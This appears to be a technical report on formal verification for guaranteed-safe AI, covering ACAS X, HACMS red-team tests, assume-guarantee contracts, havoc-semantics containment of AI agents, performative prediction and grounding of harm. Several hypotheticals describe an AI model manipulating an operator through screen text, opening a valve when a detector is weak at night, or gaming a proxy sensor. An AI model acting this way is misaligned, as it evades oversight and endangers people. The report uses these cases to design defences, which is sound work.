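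*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network's outputs break a rule. It tests the method on the standard set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table in a compact logical form instead of a network. Engineers can check this form exactly, even against rules that relate several quantities, such as when to stay silent about a slower aircraft approaching from behind. Both papers check rules about the system's advice, so a proof about collisions would still need a model of flight.

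### HACMS: proofs under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested formal methods against hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results; Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA. One team secured a small quadcopter and then applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people.

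A red team of professional attackers had six weeks and all the source code and design documents for each test. They could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. In the first test, before any changes, they took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

The defenders then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with a new operating system called eChronos and flight code in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

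In the next, harder test, the communications computer ran seL4, the verified operating-system core, which kept the critical code in a separate compartment from Linux and an unverified camera application. The red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. They could destroy the camera application, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight of either aircraft.

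Six weeks without a break-in is a strong test result given how much access the attackers had, but it covers only the attacks they tried. The proofs also cover attacks that nobody tried, as long as their assumptions hold. They don't rule out jamming the radio link, because none of the proved properties requires messages to arrive.

CompCert, a verified compiler whose existence helped persuade DARPA to fund the programme, shows where faults can remain after verification. The researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. He found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler after six years of processor time.

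Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that ARIA's approach is possible in principle, but notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. The proof of seL4 is about fifty times as long as the code.

### Combining proofs of separate parts

Engineers can limit that effort by verifying each component separately. HACMS engineers did this with *assume-guarantee contracts*, which specify how a component will behave if its surroundings meet a stated condition. The contracts are compatible if every component's assumption follows from what the others guarantee.

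Suppose a second tank upstream feeds the tank in our example. Policy A's certificate assumes that the inflow stays within its normal range, which the upstream controller guarantees with a probability of at least 99.5% a day. The probability that the inflow leaves this range is then at most 0.5%, and the probability that the tank overflows under normal inflow is at most 1.25%. The total probability of an overflow is therefore at most 1.75%, whether or not the two risks are independent, which is within the 2% limit. If the upstream guarantee were only 99%, the bound would be 2.25% and the combination would fail verification, even though neither controller had changed.

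Contracts need more care when they form a circle. Suppose two tanks feed each other, and each controller's contract guarantees a low outflow as long as the other's outflow is low. Both outflows can then be high without violating either contract. The usual remedy is to add time to the contracts, so that a low inflow this minute guarantees a low outflow next minute. If both outflows start low, they then stay low indefinitely. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) note in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that suitable contracts are also harder to find in a circle, because every part may affect every other.

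In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) give a general algebra for such combinations and extend it from safety to stability. ARIA funded the work. Engineers prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far a system is from its resting point, much as a pendulum's energy does, and decreases as the system settles. If a component has inputs, the function may rise, but the inputs limit how much.

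Two stable parts can be unstable together. Let x and y measure how far the levels of two connected tanks are from their targets, and let x′ and y′ be their rates of change. Suppose that x′ ≤ −x + 0.5y and y′ ≤ −y + 0.5x. Adding these gives (x + y)′ ≤ −0.5(x + y), so the total shrinks. If the coupling is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the sum becomes (x + y)′ ≤ 0.2(x + y), which allows the total to grow. In their April 2026 paper, Capucci and Myers track how much of each part's natural decay the connections use up, and they can certify the whole system as stable only if some decay is left. The result is theoretical so far. They leave practical tools to future work and plan to extend the algebra to supermartingale certificates.

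### How far the analogy goes

Invariants, envelopes and contracts work for any system that someone can describe exactly, not only aircraft. The ACAS X work led to improvements even though it never reached a complete guarantee, so a partial analysis of an AI system could also be useful.

The first difficulty is modelling the plant. The ACAS X model is credible mainly because aircraft obey known laws of motion and have physical limits on their agility. There are no comparable laws for predicting how a labour market or an electorate will respond to an AI system. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. They add that a model which allows for everything would probably produce too many false alarms for verification to be useful. Cleaveland's team avoided this by limiting how fast the intruder aircraft could accelerate, but nobody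 has a comparable limit for a society.

A general AI also differs from ACAS X as a controller. ACAS X chooses from a short list of advisories, using a table that stays fixed during a flight. A general AI can write programs, place orders and make arguments, so its possible actions are much harder to list.

It may also make errors in the model more dangerous. In the braking example, a controller that tries to go as fast as possible will accelerate whenever the rule permits, so it will often have only just enough room to stop. That is when a wet road is most dangerous. A cautious driver could rely on the same wrong figure for years without an accident. A model's good record with ordinary controllers is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable under a powerful optimiser.

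Engineers normally fix the operating conditions as well. The ACAS X table covers height differences of up to 8,000 feet and closing speeds of up to 2,500 feet per second, so anyone can tell when an encounter falls outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers of powerful AI should assume conditions will change, partly because the AI itself will create new situations. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs. This helps if a sensor can detect the change in time to act, as a car might with a wet road.

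The nearest precedent for containing an unverified AI may be the Linux compartment in HACMS. The containment worked because the attackers' software could affect the rest of the aircraft only through channels that seL4 controlled. An AI that talks to its operators can also affect the world by influencing their decisions, and nobody has a verified specification of how operators behave.

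## Putting people and the AI into the world model

An AI that talks to its operators can act through them, so a world model that describes only the machinery leaves out some of the AI's effects. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model need not describe the world completely, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting.

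### Tracing the channels

The easiest way to decide what to include in the world model is to work backwards from the specification. The tank's specification covers only overflow, so engineers start with the water level and ask what can change it. The inflow and the outlet pump can, so they then ask what can change those. Rain affects the inflow, and the pump depends on the controller's signal, its own mechanical condition, and anyone who can run it by hand.

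The modelers also ask whether the AI's output can affect each factor. Rain belongs in the model, but its probabilities stay the same whatever the AI does. If an operator reads the AI's messages, the model has to cover how the operator reacts to them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses graphs for this kind of analysis, with arrows showing which variables influence which. A channel is any path of arrows from the AI's output to a variable in the specification.

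| Path from the AI to an overflow | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Pump setting → outflow → level | Hourly probabilities for each setting |
| Frequent changes of setting → pump wear → outflow → level | A variable for the pump's condition, or a limit on how often the setting changes |
| Text on a screen → operator → pump → level | How often the operator takes over, for any text the AI may display |
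| Published forecast → neighbours' water use → inflow → level | A range of inflows wide enough to include the neighbours' reactions |

Engineers can leave a channel out of the world model if they block it, for instance by removing the screen, or show that its effect fits within the safety margin. The fact that nobody intended the AI to use the channel isn't enough reason to leave it out.

### Allowing more than can happen

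Any usable model treats some different situations as the same. Suppose a model of a tank has two states, Low for levels below 80 cm and High for levels of 80 cm or more. The real level can rise or fall by up to 10 cm an hour. From 40 cm, the tank will still be Low an hour later, but from 75 cm it may be Low or High. Both levels are the same state in the model, so the model has to allow Low to become High within an hour. This makes it an over-approximation, meaning that it also allows changes the real tank can't make, such as going from 40 cm to High in an hour.

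Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition for when such a simplification is safe, which they call *sound abstraction*. Take any real level and compare two procedures:

- Let the real tank run for an hour, then label the result Low or High.
- Label the starting level, then look up what the model allows next.

The model is sound if every label you can get by running the real system and then labelling the result is also one you can get by labelling the starting state and then running the model. In the paper's notation, this is f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, with composition read from left to right, where f is the real behaviour, a is the labelling and g is the model's behaviour. A model in which Low always stays Low fails this test at 75 cm.

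Every real run has a counterpart in a sound model, so if no run of the model ends in an overflow, no real run does either. But the model may also have runs that can't really happen, and these can prevent us from proving things that are true of the real tank. For example, a tank that starts at 40 cm can't become High within three hours, but we can't prove this with the two-state model because it doesn't record the starting level. Splitting Low into several states would make the proof possible, but it would also make the model larger.

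Probabilities need the same care. In the three-state tank model, the chance of going from normal (N) to high (H) in an hour is 5%. If the chance is at most 5% at every normal water level, policy A's certificate remains valid, because the expected score is greatest, among these chances, at 5%. If 5% is only an average over all normal levels, the chance may be much higher when the water is just below the threshold, and the proof no longer applies.

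In principle, engineers could prove that a model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such models near the top of their scale. But they note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest combining rigorous models for sensors with weaker ones for social effects in one system.

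### Three ways to model an operator

Suppose an operator can take over the tank's pump by hand whenever an hour begins with a high level. The operator means well but reacts too slowly. In an hour with an override, the tank overflows with probability 0.10, stays high with probability 0.60 and returns to normal with probability 0.30. Under policy A, those probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The model still needs a description of when the operator steps in.

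#### A fitted probabilistic model

Engineers can estimate the operator's behaviour from records. If overrides occur in 1% of the high hours on record, the certificate method gives an overflow bound of about 1.4% a day. With a fitted model, engineers don't have to design the controller for behaviour that hardly ever occurs. The model can also include much more than a single override rate. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models of pilots that cover perception, decision-making, action and error, including formal task models that a verification tool can explore.

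Fitted models are least reliable for rare behaviour, which is often what matters most for safety. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested such models on drone recordings of German motorway traffic. Existing methods aimed for a failure probability of 0.1% or more per ten seconds, and even 0.1% would mean a safety violation about every three hours. The researchers argue that self-driving cars need a probability of 10⁻⁸ or less.

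The models were given the lane each driver was heading for and were tested only on situations like those in the training data, which made the task easier. Even so, models based on the normal distribution became highly inaccurate for events rarer than about 1 in 100. Estimating the limits directly from data avoids assuming a distribution, but reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving. By comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

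The tank needs far less data because its limit is 2%. About 150 high hours (roughly four months of operation) without an override would show with 95% confidence that the override rate is below 2%. A more serious problem for the tank is that the operator may behave differently under a new policy.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that a driving simulator may predict one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly but be unreliable for a new policy. The new policy may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction because the old policy never provoked it. Logs of an operator working with one AI policy have the same limitation, since they may not show how the operator would react to a different one.

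#### Full nondeterminism

The model can instead allow the operator to override in any high hour, without assigning that a probability. The proof then holds for every operator, including a careless or malicious one, as long as an override has the effects given above.

Dalrymple and colleagues favour nondeterminism partly because it keeps the model interpretable. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A list of a person's possible actions is much easier to audit than a large network that predicts which one they will take.

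Leaving the operator free makes the guarantee much weaker. The certificate then gives H a score of 2/9 and allows a rise of 1/90 an hour, so the bound after 24 hours is 24/90, or 26.7%. The exact probability for an operator who overrides at every opportunity is about 22%, so no better proof could bring the bound under 2%.

Traffic has the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to rule out such situations is never to leave the car park. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that worst-case assumptions about other drivers often make planning impossible or make the car far too cautious.

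#### Nondeterminism with a stated bound

A compromise is to leave the operator's choices open but limit how often overrides can happen. If the chance of an override in any high hour is at most q, the certificate gives this bound on the daily overflow probability:

1.2 × (0.01 + 0.09q) / (0.96 − 0.51q)

| Greatest chance of an override in a high hour | Certificate's bound | Exact worst case | Within 2%? |
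|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 1.19% | Yes |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | Yes |
| 6% | 1.99% | 1.9% | Yes |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.4% | No |
| 100% (free operator) | 26.7% | 22% | No |

The bound reaches 2% when q is about 6%. The operator's choices can depend on earlier hours, but the ceiling has to hold in every high hour, whatever happened before. A yearly average of 2% isn't enough, because an operator could meet it by overriding constantly on a few bad days, and on those days the risk would be close to the free operator's.

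The form of the bound also matters. A limit of "at most one override a day" fails. The tank has about a 69% chance of becoming high early enough in the day for an override to cause an overflow, and one override then carries a 10% risk, so the chance of an overflow from that override alone is nearly 7%. Limiting overrides to 2% of high hours allows only about one every 40 days.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use stated bounds in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. As in the stop-line example, the rear car may accelerate for a second before it brakes, so it could need 69.4 metres to stop. If the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 metres before stopping, so a gap of 44.4 metres is enough. Without a limit on its braking, the front car could stop instantly, so the gap would have to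 be the full 69.4 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 metres, and a car following at 44.4 metres could hit it.

A looser limit lets the proof cover more real situations but makes the car slower and more disruptive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these figures. A later account, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), states explicitly that the proof for each vehicle assumes that the others act responsibly. Cheng and colleagues also recommend contracts of this kind, such as a rule that a driver may not pretend to yield and then speed up.

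A bound is most useful when something enforces it. If the 2% figure comes only from old logs, it has the same weakness as a fitted model. An interlock that disables manual control while the level is high would reduce the override rate to zero, and engineers could verify it without understanding the operator. But the interlock would also stop a skilled operator from rescuing the tank when the pump controller fails, so the team would have to weigh the two risks.

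### Modelling the AI as an arbitrary source

The world model also needs to include the AI. If the AI's policy is fixed and known, as policy A is, the world model can use exactly what the policy does in each state. This gives a tight bound, but retraining the AI invalidates it, and nobody can yet analyse a frontier model this way.

The alternative is to assume nothing about how the AI chooses its outputs. The world model includes every output that the AI's interface permits, and the proof has to cover every sequence of them. Verification researchers call this *havoc* semantics. It treats the AI the same way as the free operator.

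In the tank example, havoc alone would not work if the interface permitted a pump setting as dangerous as a late override. The hourly test makes it workable because the test's 1.25% bound holds for any source of proposals, even an AI that is trying to flood the building.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied havoc semantics to an *agentic framework*, the ordinary software that turns a language model's outputs into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. They represented the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action from a fixed list of types. Their main theorem combines two proofs:

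- An abstract model of the framework obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- A detailed model *refines* the abstract one. The two start in matching states, and every step of the detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action. If the abstract step is safe, so is the detailed one.

Whatever the AI does, each run of the detailed model therefore has a safe abstract counterpart. The same reasoning lets a proof about a sound abstraction apply to the real tank.

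Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with an interface of four action types. They proved in the verification language Dafny that the framework permits file reads only inside a chosen folder, tool calls only from an approved list, and no more than a set number of steps. A compiler then turned the verified code into Python, and in tests the program rejected every forbidden action.

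These results hold however capable the AI is, but they assume that every external effect it can have passes through the verified interface. This assumption is called *effect exclusivity*. The proof does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware.

The proof covers very little if the interface is so wide that one permitted action is to run any command on the computer. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness and manipulation, because their policy refers to actions and not to what a message means. The proof can therefore restrict which tools an AI uses to contact an operator, but not how persuasive its messages are.

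### How unmodelled advice voids the guarantee

Suppose the tank's engineers have verified policy A together with an operator who overrides in at most 2% of high hours. The bound is 1.5%, so the tank passes. They later let the AI display advice on the operator's screen, but they don't add this channel to the model because the AI's text can't move the pump.

The advice makes the operator more anxious, and the override rate rises from 2% to 10%. The bound for the real tank is now 2.5%, and the exact worst-case probability is about 2.4%, so the tank no longer meets its specification. Policy A hasn't changed, and the checker still accepts the old certificate.

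Accurate but badly worded warnings could have the same effect even if the AI didn't intend it. An AI that did want an overflow could search for the most alarming wording, and the engineers could predict little about how people would react to it from measurements of their reactions to ordinary messages.

Once the model includes the screen, the 2% ceiling has to hold for any text the AI can display, which is a far stronger claim than a 2% ceiling with no screen. Engineers could make the claim more credible by replacing free text with a few fixed messages and studying how operators react to each. The interlock wouldn't need this restriction, because it would work for any text.

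### Predictions that change what they predict

Putting the AI into the world model creates a loop if the AI consults the same model. To predict the AI's next action, the model would have to predict what the AI will conclude from the model, including from the model's prediction of that action. Havoc avoids this loop because it only lists the actions the AI could take, without predicting which one it will take. The loop can return, however, if people react to the AI's predictions.

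Suppose the AI announces the daily overflow risk, and the operator overrides in a share of high hours equal to four times the announced figure, up to 100%. For simplicity, treat the certificate's bound as the actual risk. If the AI announces nothing, the operator leaves the pump alone and the risk is 1.25%. If the AI announces 1.25%, the operator overrides in 5% of high hours and the risk becomes 1.86%. If the AI corrects its announcement to 1.86%, the risk rises to about 2.2%. Further corrections settle at 2.5%, where the announcement matches the risk. The tank stays within its limit if the AI announces nothing or 1.25%, but not if it announces the accurate figure of 2.5%.

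Economists have argued about such predictions for almost a century. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would always invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. Let R(p) be the outcome after someone announces the forecast p. If p and R(p) both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, there is at least one *fixed point*, a forecast p for which R(p) = p, so the outcome matches the forecast.

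Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a different operator leaves the pump alone after an announcement above 2%, but overrides in 10% of high hours after an announcement of 2% or less. An announcement above 2% then produces a risk of 1.25%, and one of 2% or less produces a risk of 2.5%, so no announcement matches the risk it produces.

There can also be several fixed points. For the operator who multiplies the announced risk by four, announcements of 2.5%, 23.4% and 26.7% all come true, and all exceed the 2% limit. An AI that had to give a true answer could still choose between a slightly unsafe tank and a very unsafe one, and the accuracy requirement wouldn't determine which. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, but that they are not always desirable.

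Rewarding accuracy may not even lead the AI to a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy when predictions don't influence events. When predictions do influence events, the one with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions, because a predictor can improve its score by changing what happens.

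#### Restricting the output

One option is to limit what the AI can say or who acts on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. Its designers reward it only for accuracy in that imagined world, so it gains nothing by influencing the real one. The paper also proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a little information. For the tank, such an oracle could light one of two lamps, and engineers could study how the operator reacts to each.

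The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to manipulate, but its answer may be wrong once someone reads it. In the tank example, it would report a risk of 1.25%, but the operator's reaction would raise the risk to 1.86%. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such an answer describes the wrong world, since whoever asks for it intends to read it.

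#### Fixing the rule for choosing

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from the choice of what to announce. For each possible announcement, the predictor answers a separate question about what would happen if that were the output. Each question has a single answer, so the predictor never has to find a fixed point. Separate code then chooses an announcement by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the candidate with less predicted harm. The code can also withhold the answer, which would be the right choice for the tank. Training never uses the results of an announcement as a reward, so the predictor has no direct incentive to steer events.

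Heitzig wants to remove even that choice by having the oracle report the smallest set of values that remains correct if the reader narrows it down and acts on any part of it. Suppose the answer must be an interval, and an announced range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. Then one end of the smallest set is the outcome that would occur if the oracle gave no answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach.

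For the tank, this interval is 1.25% to 2.5%. Part of it lies outside the permitted range of 0 to 2%, so the verifier would reject the arrangement. The interval leaves out 23.4% and 26.7% because corrections that start from silence never reach them. A variant of the rule that includes every fixed point would give 1.25% to 26.7%, which is more even-handed but much less informative. Both rules need a good estimate of how people would react to announcements that haven't been made yet, and Heitzig lists obtaining one as an open problem.

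#### Covering every reaction

A nondeterministic model doesn't need that estimate, because the proof covers every reaction the model allows, whichever announcement caused it. With a free operator, the bound is 26.7% whatever the AI announces. If equipment keeps the chance of an override below 6% in every high hour, the tank meets its limit for any forecast the AI publishes, and nobody has to find a fixed point.

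## Writing the specification in the model's variables

A world model can describe the tank, its operator and the AI without defining what counts as safe. People usually state safety requirements in ordinary words, but a verifier can work only with the model's variables. *Grounding* a requirement means tying each of its words to those variables and, through them, to something people can measure.

### Grounding a requirement

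Suppose the tank stands beside a road, and the local council requires that "the road must not flood". The team can ground this requirement in four steps:

1. List the terms that need a definition.
2. Bind each term to a numerical limit or to a *predicate*, which is a condition on the model's variables that is either true or false.
3. Name the measurement that would check it in the real world.
4. Record the gap between the formal version and the ordinary meaning.

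| Term | Binding in the tank model | Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the road" | No variable, so the team counts every overflow as reaching the road | A survey of where the water runs | Some overflows may run into a drain instead. |
| "flood" | State O | The level sensor | A burst pipe can flood the road while the tank is in N. |
| "must not" | At most a 2% chance of reaching O within 24 hours | The number of days with an overflow | The limit allows about seven such days a year, and the council may have meant never. |

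The burst pipe is the most serious gap, because policy A's certificate would remain valid while water from the pipe covered the road. The team could add the pipe to the model, or ask the council to accept the narrower requirement "the tank must not overflow". It could also state an explicit assumption that all causes outside the model together flood the road on no more than 0.75% of days. The certificate bounds the overflow risk at 1.25% a day, so the road's total flood risk would then stay within 2%. The team can check the assumption against maintenance and weather records.

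Measurement error also changes the specification. Suppose the tank overflows above 100%, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 3 percentage points. A reading of 98% could then mean a true level of 101%, so the specification has to limit the reading to 97%. This wastes some capacity, because the true level may be only 94% when the reading is 97%. The 3-point figure is also an assumption. If the sensor is occasionally off by more, the chance of a larger error has to fit within the same 0.75% allowance as the chance of a burst pipe.

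### How the specification and the model limit each other

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. Three states are enough to express "the tank must not overflow". A rule that no more than 50 litres may reach the road needs a variable for volume, and a rule that the pump must not run dry needs a state for a low level. Recording whether the pipe is intact or burst would double the three states to six. It therefore makes sense to draft the specification before deciding how detailed the model should be.

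The world model also limits what engineers can specify. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, they would need a world model that predicts what each reader will do with the advice and what will result. They could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful. That avoids predicting the outcome, but as Dalrymple's team points out, it requires a reliable way to extract an AI's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box system.

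A requirement is sometimes easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. "The car does not hit anyone" can be stated using only positions and sizes, but nobody has a complete formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in an image.

If the model has no variable for what people care about, a team may settle for a proxy that is easier to measure. If the specification limits only the reading of a moisture sensor at one kerb, a controller could satisfy it by releasing water further along the road. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure can stop working once someone optimises for it, even if it works well in ordinary conditions. A specification for a powerful optimiser therefore has to be more accurate than one for an ordinary controller.

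### When the model's concepts change

Suppose engineers replace the tank's three states with the water level h in centimetres, and the rim is at 120 cm. The correct translation of the old specification forbids h > 120 at every moment of the day, not just at the end. In the old model state O is permanent, so being in O after 24 hours means that the tank overflowed at some point during the day. In the new model the level can fall again, so a tank that overflows at noon and drains by evening would satisfy "h is at most 120 at the end of the day", even though it would break the old specification.

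A safe translation forbids every real behaviour that the old specification forbade, and possibly more. The team can look for mistakes by applying both versions to recorded and simulated days and examining every day where the results differ.

Some concepts have no exact translation. If the new model tracks only the total volume in ten connected tanks, the team can't express "tank 3 has overflowed", because the same total can be divided among the tanks in many ways. The team could keep the total below the capacity of one tank, which would prevent any overflow but leave nine-tenths of the storage unused. Otherwise it has to keep the old variable or give up the requirement.

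A term can also come to have two possible meanings. If an AI assistant takes over some of the operator's duties, people have to decide whether a rule about "the operator" now covers the assistant, because the answer can't be derived from the model.

### A definition of harm

Harm is much harder to ground than flooding. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from a definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. It uses a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, and gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. It also needs a *default utility*, which is roughly what the person could normally expect. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

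- The utility of the outcome is below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose the AI lowers the tank by pumping water into a lane, which leaves a neighbour with a utility of 0.3. The default utility is 0.5, and pumping the water into a river would have given the neighbour 0.6. The AI has harmed the neighbour, because 0.3 is below both the default and what the neighbour would have had if the water had gone into the river.

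| Default | Outcome | Alternative | Harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | The outcome is below the default, and the alternative was better. |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | No | The neighbour missed a benefit but is still above the default. |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No | The neighbour could expect even less. |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No | The only alternative was worse. |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes | The alternative was better, although it was also below the default. |

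(The appendix's own illustration of causation swaps two values. If X = 2 rather than X = 3 caused Y = 1 rather than Y = 0, then setting X to 3 should give Y = 0, but the text has Y = 1.)

The default is the number most open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects it. The causes and utilities can be identical, but only the American waiter is harmed, because the default there includes a tip. They regard this flexibility as a strength and give no general method for choosing the default. For an AI system, someone has to choose the default in advance, and a low one would permit a lot of damage.

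The appendix uses a simple test of causation, which compares what happened with what would have happened under the alternative action. Beckers and colleagues explain why this isn't always enough. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple test finds no harm. The full definition lets the analyst hold some facts at their actual values. The rebels did not kill the refugees, and with that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not attacked.

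The verdict can also depend on which actions the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its driver is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures the driver. The driver's utility is 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and the default utility is 1.

If doing nothing is the only other action in the model, the car did not harm the driver under the simple test. Under the full definition it did, but this was not *strict harm*, because doing nothing would have been worse. The driver claims that an alert would have left enough time to swerve safely. If the model includes alerting the driver as an action and the driver is right, the car strictly harmed the driver.

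The definition determines whether harm occurred in one course of events, and a specification can then limit how often it occurs. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, extends the approach to amounts of harm. Deciding whether harm occurred is computationally hard in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the causal models to be small enough to check every possibility, but a world model for a general-purpose AI would probably be too large for that.

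### Comparing the AI with doing nothing

A specification can instead limit the harm that the AI adds. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives an example that runs the world model twice with the same unknowns, such as the same rain and the same equipment failures. One run uses the AI controller and the other uses a controller that does nothing. The specification is:

P(someone is harmed under the AI but would be unharmed under "do nothing") < 10⁻⁴

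Ammann kept this kind of comparison as an example in the 2026 version of the thesis.

In the tank example, an overflow counts as harm. Suppose that doing nothing means leaving the pump at its last setting, which causes an overflow on 5% of days. Policy A causes one on about 1.2% of days. If those are all days of extreme rain on which the untouched pump would also have failed, policy A adds no harm and passes. If the untouched pump would not have overflowed on any of those days, policy A adds a risk of about 1.2%, 120 times the limit. We can't tell which is true from the two percentages alone.

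Medical trials have the same limitation. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, note that a randomised trial shows how patients fare under each treatment, but not how any one patient would have fared under both. The trial can therefore give only a range for the share of patients whom a treatment harms. A world model can give a single figure if it specifies which unknowns the two runs share. But two models that fit every observation equally well can give different figures, so people have to trust a part of the model that no experiment can test directly.

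The result also depends on what "do nothing" means. If it means switching the pump off, the tank may overflow almost every day, so hardly any overflow under the AI would count as added harm. An AI that does nothing always passes, even if a simple warning would have saved someone. Policy A could fail even though it cuts overflows by three-quarters, because the specification doesn't count prevented harm in a policy's favor.

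The baseline can instead be a person working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this baseline for systems that advise experts, so advice can cause harm only when the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, ordinary data is enough to estimate the average harm, or at least to bound it.

A moving baseline can also make each change look like an improvement even when the end result is worse than the starting point. Sawant and Stensrud describe a hypothetical choice between three ways of managing tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. A controller could get worse in the same way if engineers compared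 each new version only with the previous one. They can avoid this by comparing every version with the same baseline.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always give a consistent ranking and which a trial can measure. But small gains for many people can then outweigh a serious injury to one person, a trade-off that a rule against doing harm would normally forbid.

### Learned predicates

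Suppose the tank has a drain valve that must never open while a person is present in the channel below. Engineers can train a neural network to recognise people and use its output as a predicate, since nobody can write "a person is present" as a formula over camera pixels. The rest of the specification can remain ordinary logic. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and specifications that AI assembles from human-audited parts are at level 5.

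The network lets the specification express the requirement, but the proof shows only that the valve never opens while the network reports a person. Suppose the valve is due to open ten times a day, someone is in the channel on 5% of those occasions, and the network misses one person in 1,000. The valve will then open on someone about once every 2,000 days. That miss rate comes from tests, so part of the guarantee again depends on testing.

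The accident rate may also depend on the AI's behaviour. Suppose the network misses one person in ten at night, and the AI learns that it can open the valve more freely then. If people are in the channel as often at night as during the day, the accident rate rises to about once in 20 days, although the proof is still valid.

The team could instead fence the channel and allow the valve to open only if the gate has stayed locked since an inspector found the channel empty. This cautious rule will sometimes keep the valve closed when opening it would be safe, but engineers can audit a lock and an inspection record much more easily than a neural network.

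Checks on the meaning of text usually need learned predicates too. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking AI-generated work against the original request. For a written message, two language models independently label each sentence, for example as describing a feature, and a program checks whether the sequence of labels obeys the rules. The result is exact only if the labels are right. In an early consistency check, the program produced an email that formally obeyed the rules by putting statements of a product's benefits in the closing lines. Shashank then added a rule that a closing line can have no other label.

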